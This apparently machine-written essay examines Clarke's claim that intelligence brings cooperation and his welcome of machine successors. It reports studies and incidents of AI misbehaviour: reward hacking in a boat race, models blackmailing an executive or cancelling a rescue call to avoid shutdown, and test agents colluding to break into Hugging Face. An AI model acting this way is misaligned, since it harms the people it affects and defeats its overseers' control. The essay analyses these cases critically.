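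Staying switched on is useful for many goals, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a machine that is switched off can reach only one outcome, while one that stays on can choose among ninety-nine others. If its goal ranked the hundred outcomes at random, being switched off would come first only one time in a hundred. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their result applies to machines that choose perfectly, and it holds for most possible goals. Developers do not pick goals at random, and real systems are far from perfect, so the proof does not give the odds for any machine that people will build.

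Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point to LeCun in 2019 with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch it off on the way. If it can press a button that disables the person, doing so raises its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, so pressing the button is the best plan even for a robot with no hatred or survival instinct.

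LeCun answered that nobody would build such a stupid robot, and that designers would add a rule against hurting people. Adding a penalty for harm does solve the coffee problem. If the penalty for disabling someone is even a fiftieth of the reward for the coffee, the robot leaves the button alone. But then people are safe because the designers remembered the penalty and set it correctly, not because the robot is intelligent.

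Designers sometimes leave things out of the goals they give machines. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, and it kept crashing and catching fire, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

Bostrom's first claim is only that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals, which is compatible with most brilliant machines being decent. This is enough to refute the rule as stated by Clarke, who held that cooperativeness rises automatically with intelligence.

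### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, once believed something very close to Clarke's rule. In a series of posts from 2008, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wrote that as a teenager in the late 1990s he had thought any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. He therefore wanted one built as soon as possible.

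He gave more of an argument than Clarke did. He admitted that he did not know what morality was or whether life had any meaning. But he reasoned that if life had a meaning, a superintelligence would find it and act on it, and if it had none, nothing mattered and people lost nothing by building the machine. Only the first case could affect anyone's decision, so he thought he could ignore the second.

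Around 2000, Yudkowsky began to doubt that intelligent machines would be friendly. He had started work on how to give a machine morals, at first only as a precaution in case he was wrong, and this made him think about how a machine chooses. In his later account, a superintelligence is a process that searches for actions that lead to some result, and nothing in the search checks whether the result is good. Natural selection also produces ingenious designs without regard for right and wrong, such as the parasitic wasp that feeds its young on living caterpillars.

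Eliezer Yudkowsky traced his mistake to treating "right" as though it meant "what would persuade any mind". In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argued that no argument could persuade every mind. A mind is a physical system, and for every system that goes from "this would be cruel" to "so I won't do it", an engineer could build another that has the same thought and acts differently.

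His earlier argument also left out the most important case, in which life matters a great deal to people and animals but the machine does not care about it. Building the machine could then destroy everything of value, and the bet that had seemed to carry no risk would be the worst one available.

Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition would object that a fully rational being that understood a moral truth would be moved to act on it. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and prediction but lack whatever else full rationality involves. It might then be irrational in Kant's sense and still be able to outwit everyone.

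### Intelligence and cooperation among people

Whether intelligence brings cooperation is partly a question that experiments can answer. The usual method is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos used it in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave people a standard test of abstract reasoning, then put high scorers and low scorers into separate groups. The groups were otherwise similar. Each player faced these payoffs:

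| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You cheat | 50 | 25 |

After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who cheated, and whose partner then stopped cooperating, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

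Groups of high scorers and groups of low scorers began by cooperating at similar rates. Cooperation then became almost complete among the high scorers and declined among the low scorers. A 2022 follow-up by the same researchers, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, linked the difference to errors in carrying out a strategy, which less intelligent players made more often. Earlier, the economist Garett Jones had collected prisoner's dilemma experiments from American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admission test.

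This supports Clarke, but the result depended on the length of the matches. When Proto and colleagues shortened matches by cutting the chance of another round, the high scorers cooperated no more than the low scorers. If the chance is one in two, steady cooperation earns 96 points and cheating a retaliating partner earns 75, so the advantage of cooperating falls from 67 points to 21, while the loss from trusting a partner who always cheats stays at 13. The intelligent players were evidently good at noticing when cooperation would earn them more. A machine with the same skill would cooperate with people for as long as they had something to offer it or could punish it.

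### Intelligence and cooperation among machines

Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University ran similar tests on language models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). They compared ordinary models, which answer at once, with reasoning models, which first work through a problem step by step and do much better in mathematics. In one game, each of four players had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pool, which the researchers doubled and shared equally among all four. If everyone gave, each player ended up with 200 points, but a player who kept the points while the other three gave ended up with 250.

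OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its points 96 per cent of the time, while the company's reasoning model o1 gave them 20 per cent of the time. Prompting an ordinary model to reason in five or six steps before choosing cut its cooperation by about half. Reasoning models were also less willing to punish selfish players, and in repeated games, groups with more of them earned less. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found similar results in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where models could choose to join a group that punished free riders. The o1 models struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently.

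A third study favours Clarke. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five copies of a model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Whatever was left each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so each copy could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most models emptied the lake. Only the most capable kept it stocked, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Models did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to think about what would happen if everybody fished as they did.

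In both games, the better reasoners did what served the goal they thought they had, so these results are less contradictory than they look. In the game with the pool, a player who wants the most points should keep them. Game theory textbooks give the same answer, which a model trained on them may simply be repeating. At the lake, a greedy player soon has nothing left to catch. The evidence is still limited because the games use imaginary points and because reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in training as well as ability.

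Researchers at Anthropic built a test much closer to HAL's situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the automatic call for help. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to do such things reduced its blackmail rate, but only to 37 per cent.

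The researchers designed these scenarios to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal, and they knew of no such case in real use. It is also unclear how far the models took the scenarios to be real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7 per cent when it wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic has since reported much lower rates for its newer models.

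AI agents did damage in July 2026, when a large group that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that hundreds of agents had worked together on the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Clarke was right that such machines would not be malevolent, but these agents cooperated with each other against an outside company.

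### Too little intelligence

Clarke's best defence is that none of these machines is intelligent enough to count against him, since he attributed malevolence to unintelligent machines. A boat that circles in flames has not understood what a race is, and agents that attack a company to learn about a test have badly misjudged what their developers wanted. On this view, better machines will not fail in these ways.

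The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made this point more precisely in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the usual case for alarm about AI uses the word intelligence in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people in everything refers to general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, while the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence refers only to skill at finding means. A machine with general intelligence could presumably also question a goal it had been given, such as making more paperclips.

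An intelligent machine can question its goals, but it has to judge them by standards its makers gave it, on purpose or by accident. If it starts with decent goals, it may improve them by reflecting on them, as people sometimes do. Understanding what others want doesn't guarantee friendliness either, since swindlers use that understanding to cheat people.

Some kinds of intelligence would help if the machine's goal were right. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, analyzes a machine that wants whatever its owner wants but is unsure what that is. For example, an action might have a four-in-five chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a one-in-five chance of being worth −20. If the machine acts at once, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first, and the owner stops it when the action is bad, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 ×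 0 = 8. A machine that recognizes its own uncertainty will therefore leave the off switch alone.

Asking the owner first works less well as the machine becomes better informed, which is a problem for Clarke. If the machine is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7. If the owner gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, asking is worth only about 9.4, so the machine does better by ignoring its owner. That may be harmless, or even good, if its goals match the owner's. If they don't, and the machine is too confident to notice, nobody will be able to stop it.

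No present experiment can rule out that Clarke's rule holds for machines far more capable than today's. But people would first have to live with machines intelligent enough to break into a company and not yet wise enough to see why they shouldn't. HAL is an example, since it could read lips and run a spaceship but could not work out how to keep a secret.

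## Why Clarke welcomed replacement, and whether it would be a catastrophe

In the last lines of his chapter, as Arsov quotes them, Clarke admitted that most people would think it bleak for humanity to end as "a pampered specimen in some biological museum", even if the machines were friendly and the museum were the whole Earth. He found that attitude hard to share. No individual exists for ever, he argued, so we have no reason to expect our species to be immortal. Nietzsche had called man a rope stretched across an abyss between the animal and the superhuman, and Clarke thought that would be "a noble purpose to have served".

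He said more about this purpose in later years. On the BBC in 1964 he called it a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things. In his 1968 Playboy essay he retold a very short story by Fredric Brown, in which a supercomputer is asked whether there is a God and replies, "Now there is." Clarke suggested that our role may be "not to worship God—but to create him". Our work would then be done, and it would be time to play. (In Brown's version another man then leaps to switch the computer off, and a bolt of lightning strikes him down. Clarke did not mention him.)

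Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. The human point of view is self-centred, and it will soon stop being the most important one.
2. Every person dies, and a species has no better claim to live for ever.
3. Whatever helps to bring about something greater has served a noble purpose, even if it then comes to an end.
4. The machines will be greater than people.
5. So people have no reason to regret their replacement.

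Clarke spent the chapter arguing that machines would be more intelligent and more versatile than humans. He never defended the claim that they would be greater, which he treated as the same thing.

Clarke also seems to have been offering comfort as much as proof. Comfort is kind only if nobody can prevent the machines from taking over, as he believed.

### What Nietzsche meant by the rope

The rope comes from the opening of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), in which the prophet Zarathustra speaks to a crowd gathered to watch a tightrope walker. He tells them that the crossing is dangerous, and that looking back, trembling and stopping are too. Soon afterwards a jester leaps over the tightrope walker, who falls. Zarathustra tells the dying man that there is nothing contemptible in having made danger his calling. Clarke mentions the abyss under the rope but leaves out this danger.

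Zarathustra also asks the crowd what they have done to surpass man. People have to make Nietzsche's superhuman out of themselves, through great sacrifice. In Clarke's forecast, machines surpass people while people look on, and then keep them comfortable. Zarathustra warns against the "last men", comfortable people with nothing left to strive for who say they have invented happiness, but the crowd shouts that it would like to be them. The pampered specimens in Clarke's museum are much closer to the last men than to Nietzsche's rope between animal and superhuman.

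Some of the text supports Clarke. Zarathustra says that man will be to the superhuman what the ape is to man, a laughing stock, which sounds like a forecast about species. But in *Ecce Homo*, written in 1888, Nietzsche mocked the "scholarly oxen" who had read the idea as Darwinism. In *The Antichrist*, written the same year, he said he was asking what type of human being people ought to breed, not what should succeed mankind in the order of species.

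Clarke borrowed the image of the rope but left out the struggle and the choice, which makes it harder to see what is noble about being the rope. He also allowed that something higher might one day replace the machines. If each stage is worthwhile only because of the next, all the value lies in the last stage, and there may not be one. If each stage is worthwhile in itself, so is human life, and ending it is a loss.

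### Stapledon and *Childhood's End*

Clarke's long view came mostly from Olaf Stapledon, an English philosopher and novelist. Clarke found Stapledon's *Last and First Men* in the public library at Minehead in 1930, when he was twelve. He wrote in 1983 that no book before or since had made such an impact on his imagination, according to *What the Devil?*, an essay on his fiction from the Society for UAP Studies, a group interested in unidentified objects in the sky.

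Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* follows eighteen human species over two billion years, nearly all of them replaced by the next. Stapledon said in his preface that he was not trying to prophesy, and that he wanted readers to see the human race in its cosmic setting and prepare their hearts for new values. In one episode the third species builds a fourth, which consists of giant brains. The brains subdue their makers but come to suspect that, without ordinary bodies, they are blind to much of what is worth caring about, so they design a fifth species, with bodies, to replace them. Stapledon had already imagined a successor that was cleverer than its makers but did not consider itself better.

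Clarke also had a more peaceful idea of the future, in which nobody has to make way for anybody else. In a 1948 address to the British Interplanetary Society, quoted by Centauri Dreams, he hoped for a "commonwealth of worlds" in which very different kinds of people would pool their experience.

Before the essay, Clarke treated the theme most famously in *Childhood's End* (1953). Aliens called the Overlords stop all wars and give humanity a century of peace and plenty, during which art and science slowly decline. Then the children begin to lose their individuality and merge with the Overmind, an enormous collective intelligence. Their parents die out, the Earth is destroyed, and the last man alive describes its destruction. An essay also titled *Childhood's End* (2016) quotes a description of this ending as one that "repudiated optimism and pessimism alike". Clarke wrote in a note at the front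 of the novel that the opinions in it were not his own.

The Overlords are far more intelligent than people, yet they can only serve the Overmind and never join it, because their kind can evolve no further. Intelligence evidently does not qualify a species to join in this story, but in the essay eight years later, Clarke treated it as almost the only thing that counted.

The Society for UAP Studies essay asks whether the children's fate is a fulfilment of humanity or its erasure. It uses the American writer Ken Wilber's distinction between development that keeps what was valuable in the earlier stage and development that deletes it. The Overmind fails this test because nothing recognisably human survives in it. The test is useful for Clarke's nonfiction too, though it gives no sharp line, since most of what a person was at four has gone by forty and few people call that a deletion.

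### Lewis and other critics

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer best known for the Narnia books, disliked this outlook. In his novel *Perelandra* (1943) he sneered at "little Interplanetary Societies", and Clarke wrote to him to complain. Lewis replied that December. He accepted that few scientists were like his villain Weston, who would do anything for the future of the species, but thought an outlook like Weston's was coming. He gave Stapledon as an example and said that *Star Maker* (1937), another of the cosmic histories, "ends in sheer devil worship".

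Lewis's argument is in the earlier novel, *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), where Weston is willing to kill Martians so that humanity can spread from world to world. The ruler of Mars questions him and is puzzled about what he loves. It is not individual people, since Weston was ready to sacrifice his companion. It is not the human body or mind either, since his descendants' bodies will have to change to live elsewhere and their minds will change too. The ruler concludes that Weston loves only the seed. This objection applies even more strongly to Clarke, because his successors will not come from human seed.

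But Lewis thought that some things may have a higher claim on humanity than its own survival. He loved *Childhood's End*, and in a letter of December 1953 he praised it partly because Clarke understood this. Clarke, though, gave the higher claim to whatever came after humanity, rather than to God as Lewis did.

The next recorded complaint in the Christian press, Martin LaBar's *Refiner's Fire* (Christianity Today, 1978), discussed Clarke's fiction and took up the comparison with Weston. LaBar, who headed the science division of a Wesleyan college in South Carolina, called it "a seductive idea" that people will become, or create, a purely mental being. He saw in it the old heresy that the body is evil in itself. He rejected it on the ground that man can never be the measure of himself, an odd reply to Clarke, who had denied that man was the measure of anything.

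LaBar's plot summaries weaken Clarke's case for welcoming replacement more. In *The City and the Stars* (1956), the peoples of the galaxy work together to create a mind without a body. The first one they make is immortal, hates everything material, and tears holes in the galaxy before they stop it. The second is benevolent. So Clarke had already imagined a successor that nobody should welcome when he told the readers of *Playboy*, five years later, that they had nothing to regret.

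Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, disagreed with Clarke about space. According to Arsov, Clarke called Mumford's view "slightly myopic" in his 1962 edition. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) warned against treating toolmaking as the centre of early human life and mistaking tools for the whole of technology. He was writing about biologists and anthropologists, but the warning also applies to Clarke, who began with tools and then judged people as tools. If language, ritual and play shaped people as much as tools did, a better tool is not necessarily an improvement on us.

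### Whose point of view matters most

When Clarke called the human point of view "self-centred" and said it would not be the most important one for much longer, he might have been predicting that machines will have more power than people, so that machines' opinions will decide what happens. He might also have been making a value judgement, that machines' opinions will deserve more weight. The prediction may come true without supporting the judgement.

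Clarke's jokes shift between the two. He wrote that the Neanderthals perhaps made "similar plaintive noises" when *Homo sapiens* turned up with his ugly vertical forehead, and that any philosopher who told them the truth would have ended in the cooking pot. On television he added that "we presume we're an improvement" on them, though we are the ones judging.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams addressed the question in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. Christopher Grau explains and defends his argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016). Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. People who rescue a human before an animal need not believe that humans matter more to the universe. It is enough that "human beings matter more to us".

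Williams next criticized the idea that some property, such as rationality or self-awareness, matters more than being human. He asked why that property should count most. One answer is that people value it, but they also value humanity. Another is that it is "simply better" for the world to contain more rationality, but this assumes that the universe favors rationality. Clarke's view that intelligence makes a successor greater is open to the same objection.

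Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He thought people who reject any preference for humans would have trouble explaining why they should not collaborate with the aliens. Those who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, as members of a culture do when a more powerful one wants to absorb them. He knew that such loyalty has often been an excuse for lies and violence, but he did not think this made it worthless.

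Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, answered Williams in an essay that asks what we owe the gods, arguing that we would have duties to beings more advanced than ourselves. He also pointed out that a racist could favour his own race just as Williams favours his own species, without giving any further reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked in practice. Racists have tended either to discriminate without stating a reason or to offer reasons that proved to be rationalisations, whereas people treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason. This may be true, but a deeply held attitude can still be wrong.

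A better objection appears in a philosophy teacher's notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. Someone who thinks that humans are not more important than other creatures also speaks from a human point of view and doesn't need a cosmic one. People can decide, as people, that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, or that a machine's life counts as much as theirs.

Even if we accept Clarke's wider point of view, his conclusion does not follow, because counting the machines' interests does not stop anyone from counting people's. If a machine mind and a human mind matter equally, destroying either is a loss, and someone who weighed both fairly would look for a way to keep both. Clarke's conclusion would require machines to matter so much more than people that human losses hardly counted.

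### Whether a species may die because people do

No individual lives for ever, and probably no species does either. But it still matters when a particular person dies, and nobody welcomes an invasion because no nation lasts for ever. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. On the scale of an eighty-year life, our species would now be twenty-four, and people regard a death at that age as a tragedy because the person could have expected to live much longer.

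Clarke had a better argument available in the previous chapter, where he wrote that death is "obviously essential for progress", because a world of immortals would soon stagnate and because people who outlive their usefulness stand in the way of others. Applied to species, this would mean that the old kind must make room for the new. But Clarke's machines would not need the room, because he expected them to leave the Earth and flourish in space, where people can hardly live.

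The comparison between a person and a species also fails for a reason that the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler explained in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He used "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to suppose that they will live to a good age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. His second case comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no more babies are born. Nobody dies early, but the people now alive are the last.

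Scheffler thought that most of us would be appalled if humanity were about to die out, and that much of what we do would start to seem pointless. Cancer research might take decades to help anyone, and reforming a school or a constitution makes sense only if there will be people to benefit. He suspected that even art and scholarship would lose some of their appeal. Yet we already know that everyone now alive will die, and we carry on with our lives. He concluded that in this respect it matters more to us that strangers will be born than that we survive.

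If he is right, Clarke had it backwards. People can bear their own deaths partly because other people will go on, and human extinction would take away that comfort.

Scheffler's evidence is a guess about how people would feel, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on it in the same book, disagreed. He thought music and friendship would be as good as ever in a dying world. A defender of Clarke could also change the story so that no more babies are born but machines keep the libraries and carry on the sciences. A mathematician might then feel that her work still had readers, though she would want to know whether the machines cared about her theorem or only stored it. The change would not console a parent or a doctor looking for a cure.

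### Whether a successor must be conscious

A machine could store everything, care about nothing and still be extremely intelligent. Clarke hardly considered this possibility. In 1968 he quoted Marvin Minsky's prediction that improving machines would show "all the phenomena associated with" consciousness and intuition, but he did not pursue the question. The computer scientist who built HAL says in *2010* that being made of carbon or silicon "makes no fundamental difference" and that each kind deserves respect, which is reasonable if the machines are conscious.

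In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a future full of marvellous technology with no conscious being left to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Williams's argument is an especially strong objection to Clarke in this case. If there is no cosmic point of view and the machines have no experiences, then no point of view remains after the last person dies, and Clarke's claim about the most important point of view refers to nothing.

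Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, published in AI & Society in 2025, argues that even conscious machines should not succeed us. He recognizes that handing over responsibility would be a relief, since life is hard and people have managed it poorly, but he thinks we should resist the temptation because ethics depends on feeling. In his view, people know that murder is wrong because they have bodies that feel pain, fear and loss. A machine could only calculate that murder is wrong, and might later reach a different answer. He compares a machine with simulated empathy to a psychopath.

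The comparison undermines Stewart's case, because psychopaths have the central nervous system that he says machines lack, and it does not make them good. Some people are also born unable to feel physical pain and still understand that they should not hurt others. Stewart's claim that a nervous system can only be grown, never built, is an assertion about future engineering. When he says that the universe has "invested" three billion years in us and that we are qualified to lead it, he relies on the cosmic point of view that Williams rejected.

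The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a more careful case in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argued that consciousness may well depend on being alive, with a body that constantly has to keep itself going, so computation alone would not produce it. He presented this as a serious possibility rather than a proof. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch stressed how hard it would be to tell whether a machine was conscious. He noted that systems trained on human writing can imitate the outward signs of feeling without feeling anything, while a truly conscious machine might be so unlike us that we failed to notice. People who followed Clarke's advice today would be handing the future to machines without knowing whether those machines were conscious.

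### Clarke's outcomes under two definitions

Whether Clarke's future is an existential catastrophe depends on the wording of the definition. Bostrom's best-known definition, from a 2013 paper, covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He added that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Many people who repeat his definition leave that out, so it is worth applying the definition both with and without it.

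Clarke described or implied four outcomes, and the fourth must be split by whether the machines are conscious. Each outcome is assumed to be permanent unless marked otherwise in the table, and the machines are assumed to live well in every case but the last.

| Outcome | Bostrom | Ord, if "humanity" means human beings | Ord, including new moral agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum: machines run everything and look after people | No | Yes | No |
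| Enclave: a million people live beside machines that later leave | No | Probably not, since people get their future back | No |
| Merger: people move into machines | No | Depends on whether they are still human | No |
| No people, conscious machines | No | Yes | No |
| No people, unconscious machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless such machines can be moral agents |

Each row describes a single outcome, judged by different standards. The museum is a catastrophe if the potential that counts is humanity's, because human beings can never again decide anything important, but a success if it is that of intelligent life from Earth, because the machines are still realising it. Clarke was cheerful about replacement because he in effect judged it by the second standard.

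Bostrom's definition also depends on the word "desirable". In the same paper he counted a future in which machines without conscious experience replace people as a failure, because it would be rich but in effect uninhabited. The table's answer for the conscious machines is "No" only on the assumption that their lives are good, and it would be "Yes" if they spent eternity fighting one another.

An event can also be terrible without meeting these definitions. Suppose that the machines killed all eight billion people and then built a splendid civilisation. This would not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's wording, and might not be one on Ord's fuller wording, but it would still be the worst crime ever committed. Clarke assumed that nobody would be killed, so that people could complain only of their loss of rank. If the machines did kill people, the victims would have good reason to object,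 whatever the machines went on to achieve.

### What would make a successor worth having

Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI safety, asked in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018) what kind of machine would be a "good successor", meaning one to which people could reasonably hand over control even if it did not share their goals. He distinguished this from the question of whether the machine's welfare matters. A tyrant's pain matters, for example, but does not make him fit to rule.

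Christiano thought many people expect to approve of whatever their artificial descendants choose to do because they picture those descendants as children. He considered corporations an equally accurate comparison. People create corporations too, and corporations can do things no individual can, but hardly anyone would want to leave the universe to one. Children take after their parents because they have human brains and grow up among humans.

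Unlike Clarke's critics, Christiano took seriously the possibility that some unaligned machines would be good successors. If so, building one might be easier than building a machine that reliably does what people want, and discovering this would be extremely useful. He wanted researchers to work on the question before anyone had to act on the answer, because people could not take back control once they had handed it over.

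Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic in *Value Is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless its goals are inherited, reliably and in detail, from human ones. For example, a machine with all our values except the wish for variety might search for the best possible experience, find it, and then repeat it for ever. A little curiosity would be useful to it only during the search. He compared omitting one value to dialling a ten-digit telephone number with one digit wrong, which does not connect the caller to someone who is nine-tenths the right person. Clarke thought that boredom would be mankind's greatest enemy, but had not considered that a successor might also need it.

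Much depends on whether the value of a future is the sum or the product of its parts, such as happiness, variety, friendship, knowledge and freedom. Suppose there are ten equally important parts, and a machine civilisation scores full marks on nine and zero on the other. It would reach 90 per cent of the best possible value if the parts are added, but zero if they are multiplied. A civilisation that scores 80 per cent on every part would reach 80 per cent as a sum but only about 11 per cent as a product. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that value may well behave more like a product, so that even a future most people would call wonderful could fall far short of the best one.

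Yudkowsky's argument looks too strong as a claim about every possible mind. Human values have changed enormously, and a Roman who enjoyed the gladiators would find much of modern life contemptible, but few people think the world has lost nearly all its value since then. The octopus also shows that a life can be worth something without detailed inheritance from ours. Its ancestors parted from our own more than 500 million years ago, and it is curious, feels pain and seems to play. But its curiosity came from a long history as an animal that had to find food and avoid being eaten, not from being clever, and a machine need not have any such history.

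Clarke took the inheritance for granted. In the final chapter of the book, which Arsov also quotes, he looked trillions of years ahead, to beings who live by the dull red light of old stars. He thought they might find colour and beauty in it, and that despite their powers they might envy us, "for we knew the universe when it was young". He gave no reason to expect that a machine would feel envy or a sense of beauty.

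## What other science-fiction writers of the period forecast

Clarke called the machine takeover a tired old cliché, and the history of the science-fiction magazines supports him. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, recounts that Hugo Gernsback, who founded the first such magazine in 1926, was complaining about the theme by 1931. He scolded writers "who should know better" for treating machines as a Frankenstein monster that people would have to destroy. Silverberg, introducing *Men and Machines*, an anthology of such stories, asked whether we are building machines that "will make humanity obsolete". Clarke posed the same question and also used the word "obsolete".

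Writers who used the idea disagreed about whether machines would surpass people, whether that would be good, and whether people could guide the outcome. Two of them, the American Isaac Asimov and the Pole Stanisław Lem, argued about it in nonfiction, as Clarke did. The others told stories, which can show how something might happen but are poor evidence that it will.

### Whether machines would surpass people

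Hayadan's *The computer and the brain according to Asimov* reprints two essays by Isaac Asimov, a biochemist by training, in translation. "Our Intelligent Servants" is a little later than Clarke's essay, since it describes computers built from integrated circuits. Clarke had argued that a machine as complex as a brain could be tiny. Asimov pointed out that it could also be enormous, so engineers who could not make the parts small enough could build a bigger machine. The fastest nerves carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal would need two and a half minutes to cross a brain 15 kilometres wide. At the speed of light, a signal crosses a computer 600 kilometres wide in a five-hundredth of a second, about as long as a nerve signal takes to cross a human brain.

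A huge machine could therefore keep pace with a brain, but it might not use its size well. A modern processor goes through about six million cycles in a five-hundredth of a second, so the far ends of Asimov's computer would have to work mostly on their own, with long waits, by a processor's standards, for each other's messages.

When people asked him how a computer could ever write a symphony, he asked whether they could write one. He argued that a genius has nothing in his head but atoms and molecules in a certain order. When people said that computers do only what they are programmed to do, he replied that brains do only what their genes program them to do, and that this program includes the ability to learn. He thought a machine as intelligent as a person could then become more intelligent, and that this might be the next step in evolution, taking centuries or perhaps only decades.

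The closest parallel in the science writing of the time is *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway (Ordway also advised Kubrick on *2001*). Clarke quoted it in his 1968 Playboy essay. MacGowan and Ordway asserted "without reservation" that a general-purpose digital computer can think, by any explicit definition of thinking. Clarke called the requirement of an explicit definition "the joker", because there are almost as many definitions as thinkers. The claim is also too strong, because "thinking is what living nerve cells do" is an explicit definition that no computer meets. The claim is plausible for definitions that list tasks, but even then it would mean only that some program could do them, and somebody would still have to find that program.

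Asimov later lost confidence for this reason. In "Reflections on Personal Computers", which Hayadan dates some fifteen years after the other essay, he called the computer a tool like the multiplication table, because the answer is already contained in what people put in. He wrote correct English by instinct and concluded that he could not program a computer to do it, since he did not know how he did it himself. He thought machines might conceivably have all the skills of the brain one day, but not in the foreseeable future. Until then, he expected people and computers to work together as two different kinds of intelligence.

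His earlier remark about learning had already answered this, since nobody needs to know how a skill works in order to build a machine that learns it. Lem made the same point at length. Lem, in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long philosophical book that Lem.pl's *Summa Technologiae* describes as an attempt at a secular rival to Thomas Aquinas, discussed an "intelligence amplifier", an idea he credited to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A digger multiplies the strength of its driver, and an amplifier would multiply intelligence in the same way. Lem reckoned that one as powerful as an industrial machine would have an IQ of 10,000. (The figure is decorative, because IQ scores rank people against one another and mean nothing that far out.)

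Lem saw a difficulty in building such a machine, because a program written by engineers seemed to limit how clever the machine could be. He proposed treating the amplifier as a "black box", a device that gives the right output for each input although nobody, including its designer, knows how. A person who jumps over a ditch solves a hard problem in mechanics without being able to write down the equations, and Lem saw no reason why a machine should have to write them down.

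Stanislaw Lem described a machine that could use language grammatically without being given the rules, and admitted that this might sound like the theatre of the absurd. Language models now write grammatical English although no engineer gave them the rules. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, by nworbmot, credits him with seeing this while most researchers were still writing rules by hand. I. J. Good was thinking along similar lines at the time.

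Lem also wanted amplifiers for a reason that Clarke did not have. He reported that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty, so twice as many discoveries took eight times as many scientists. At that rate everyone on Earth would be a scientist within about fifty years, and science would have to slow down. The *Nautilus* article about Lem, *The Book No One Read*, concludes that human obsolescence "in one form or another is unavoidable" if civilisation is not to decay.

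Lem himself was more cautious. He thought large numbers of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number could not grow for ever either. By his figures, doubling the research force brings only about 26 per cent more discoveries.

### Whether it would be good

In "Our Intelligent Servants", Asimov suggested that machines might be as kind as they were intelligent, and would let us die out rather than destroy us, perhaps keeping a few of us as pets. Given what people were doing to themselves and to every other living thing, he wrote, perhaps it was time for us to go, and the real danger might be that computers good enough to replace us would arrive too late. Author Wars lists a 1969 Asimov essay whose title, "And It Will Serve Us Right", suggests a similar view.

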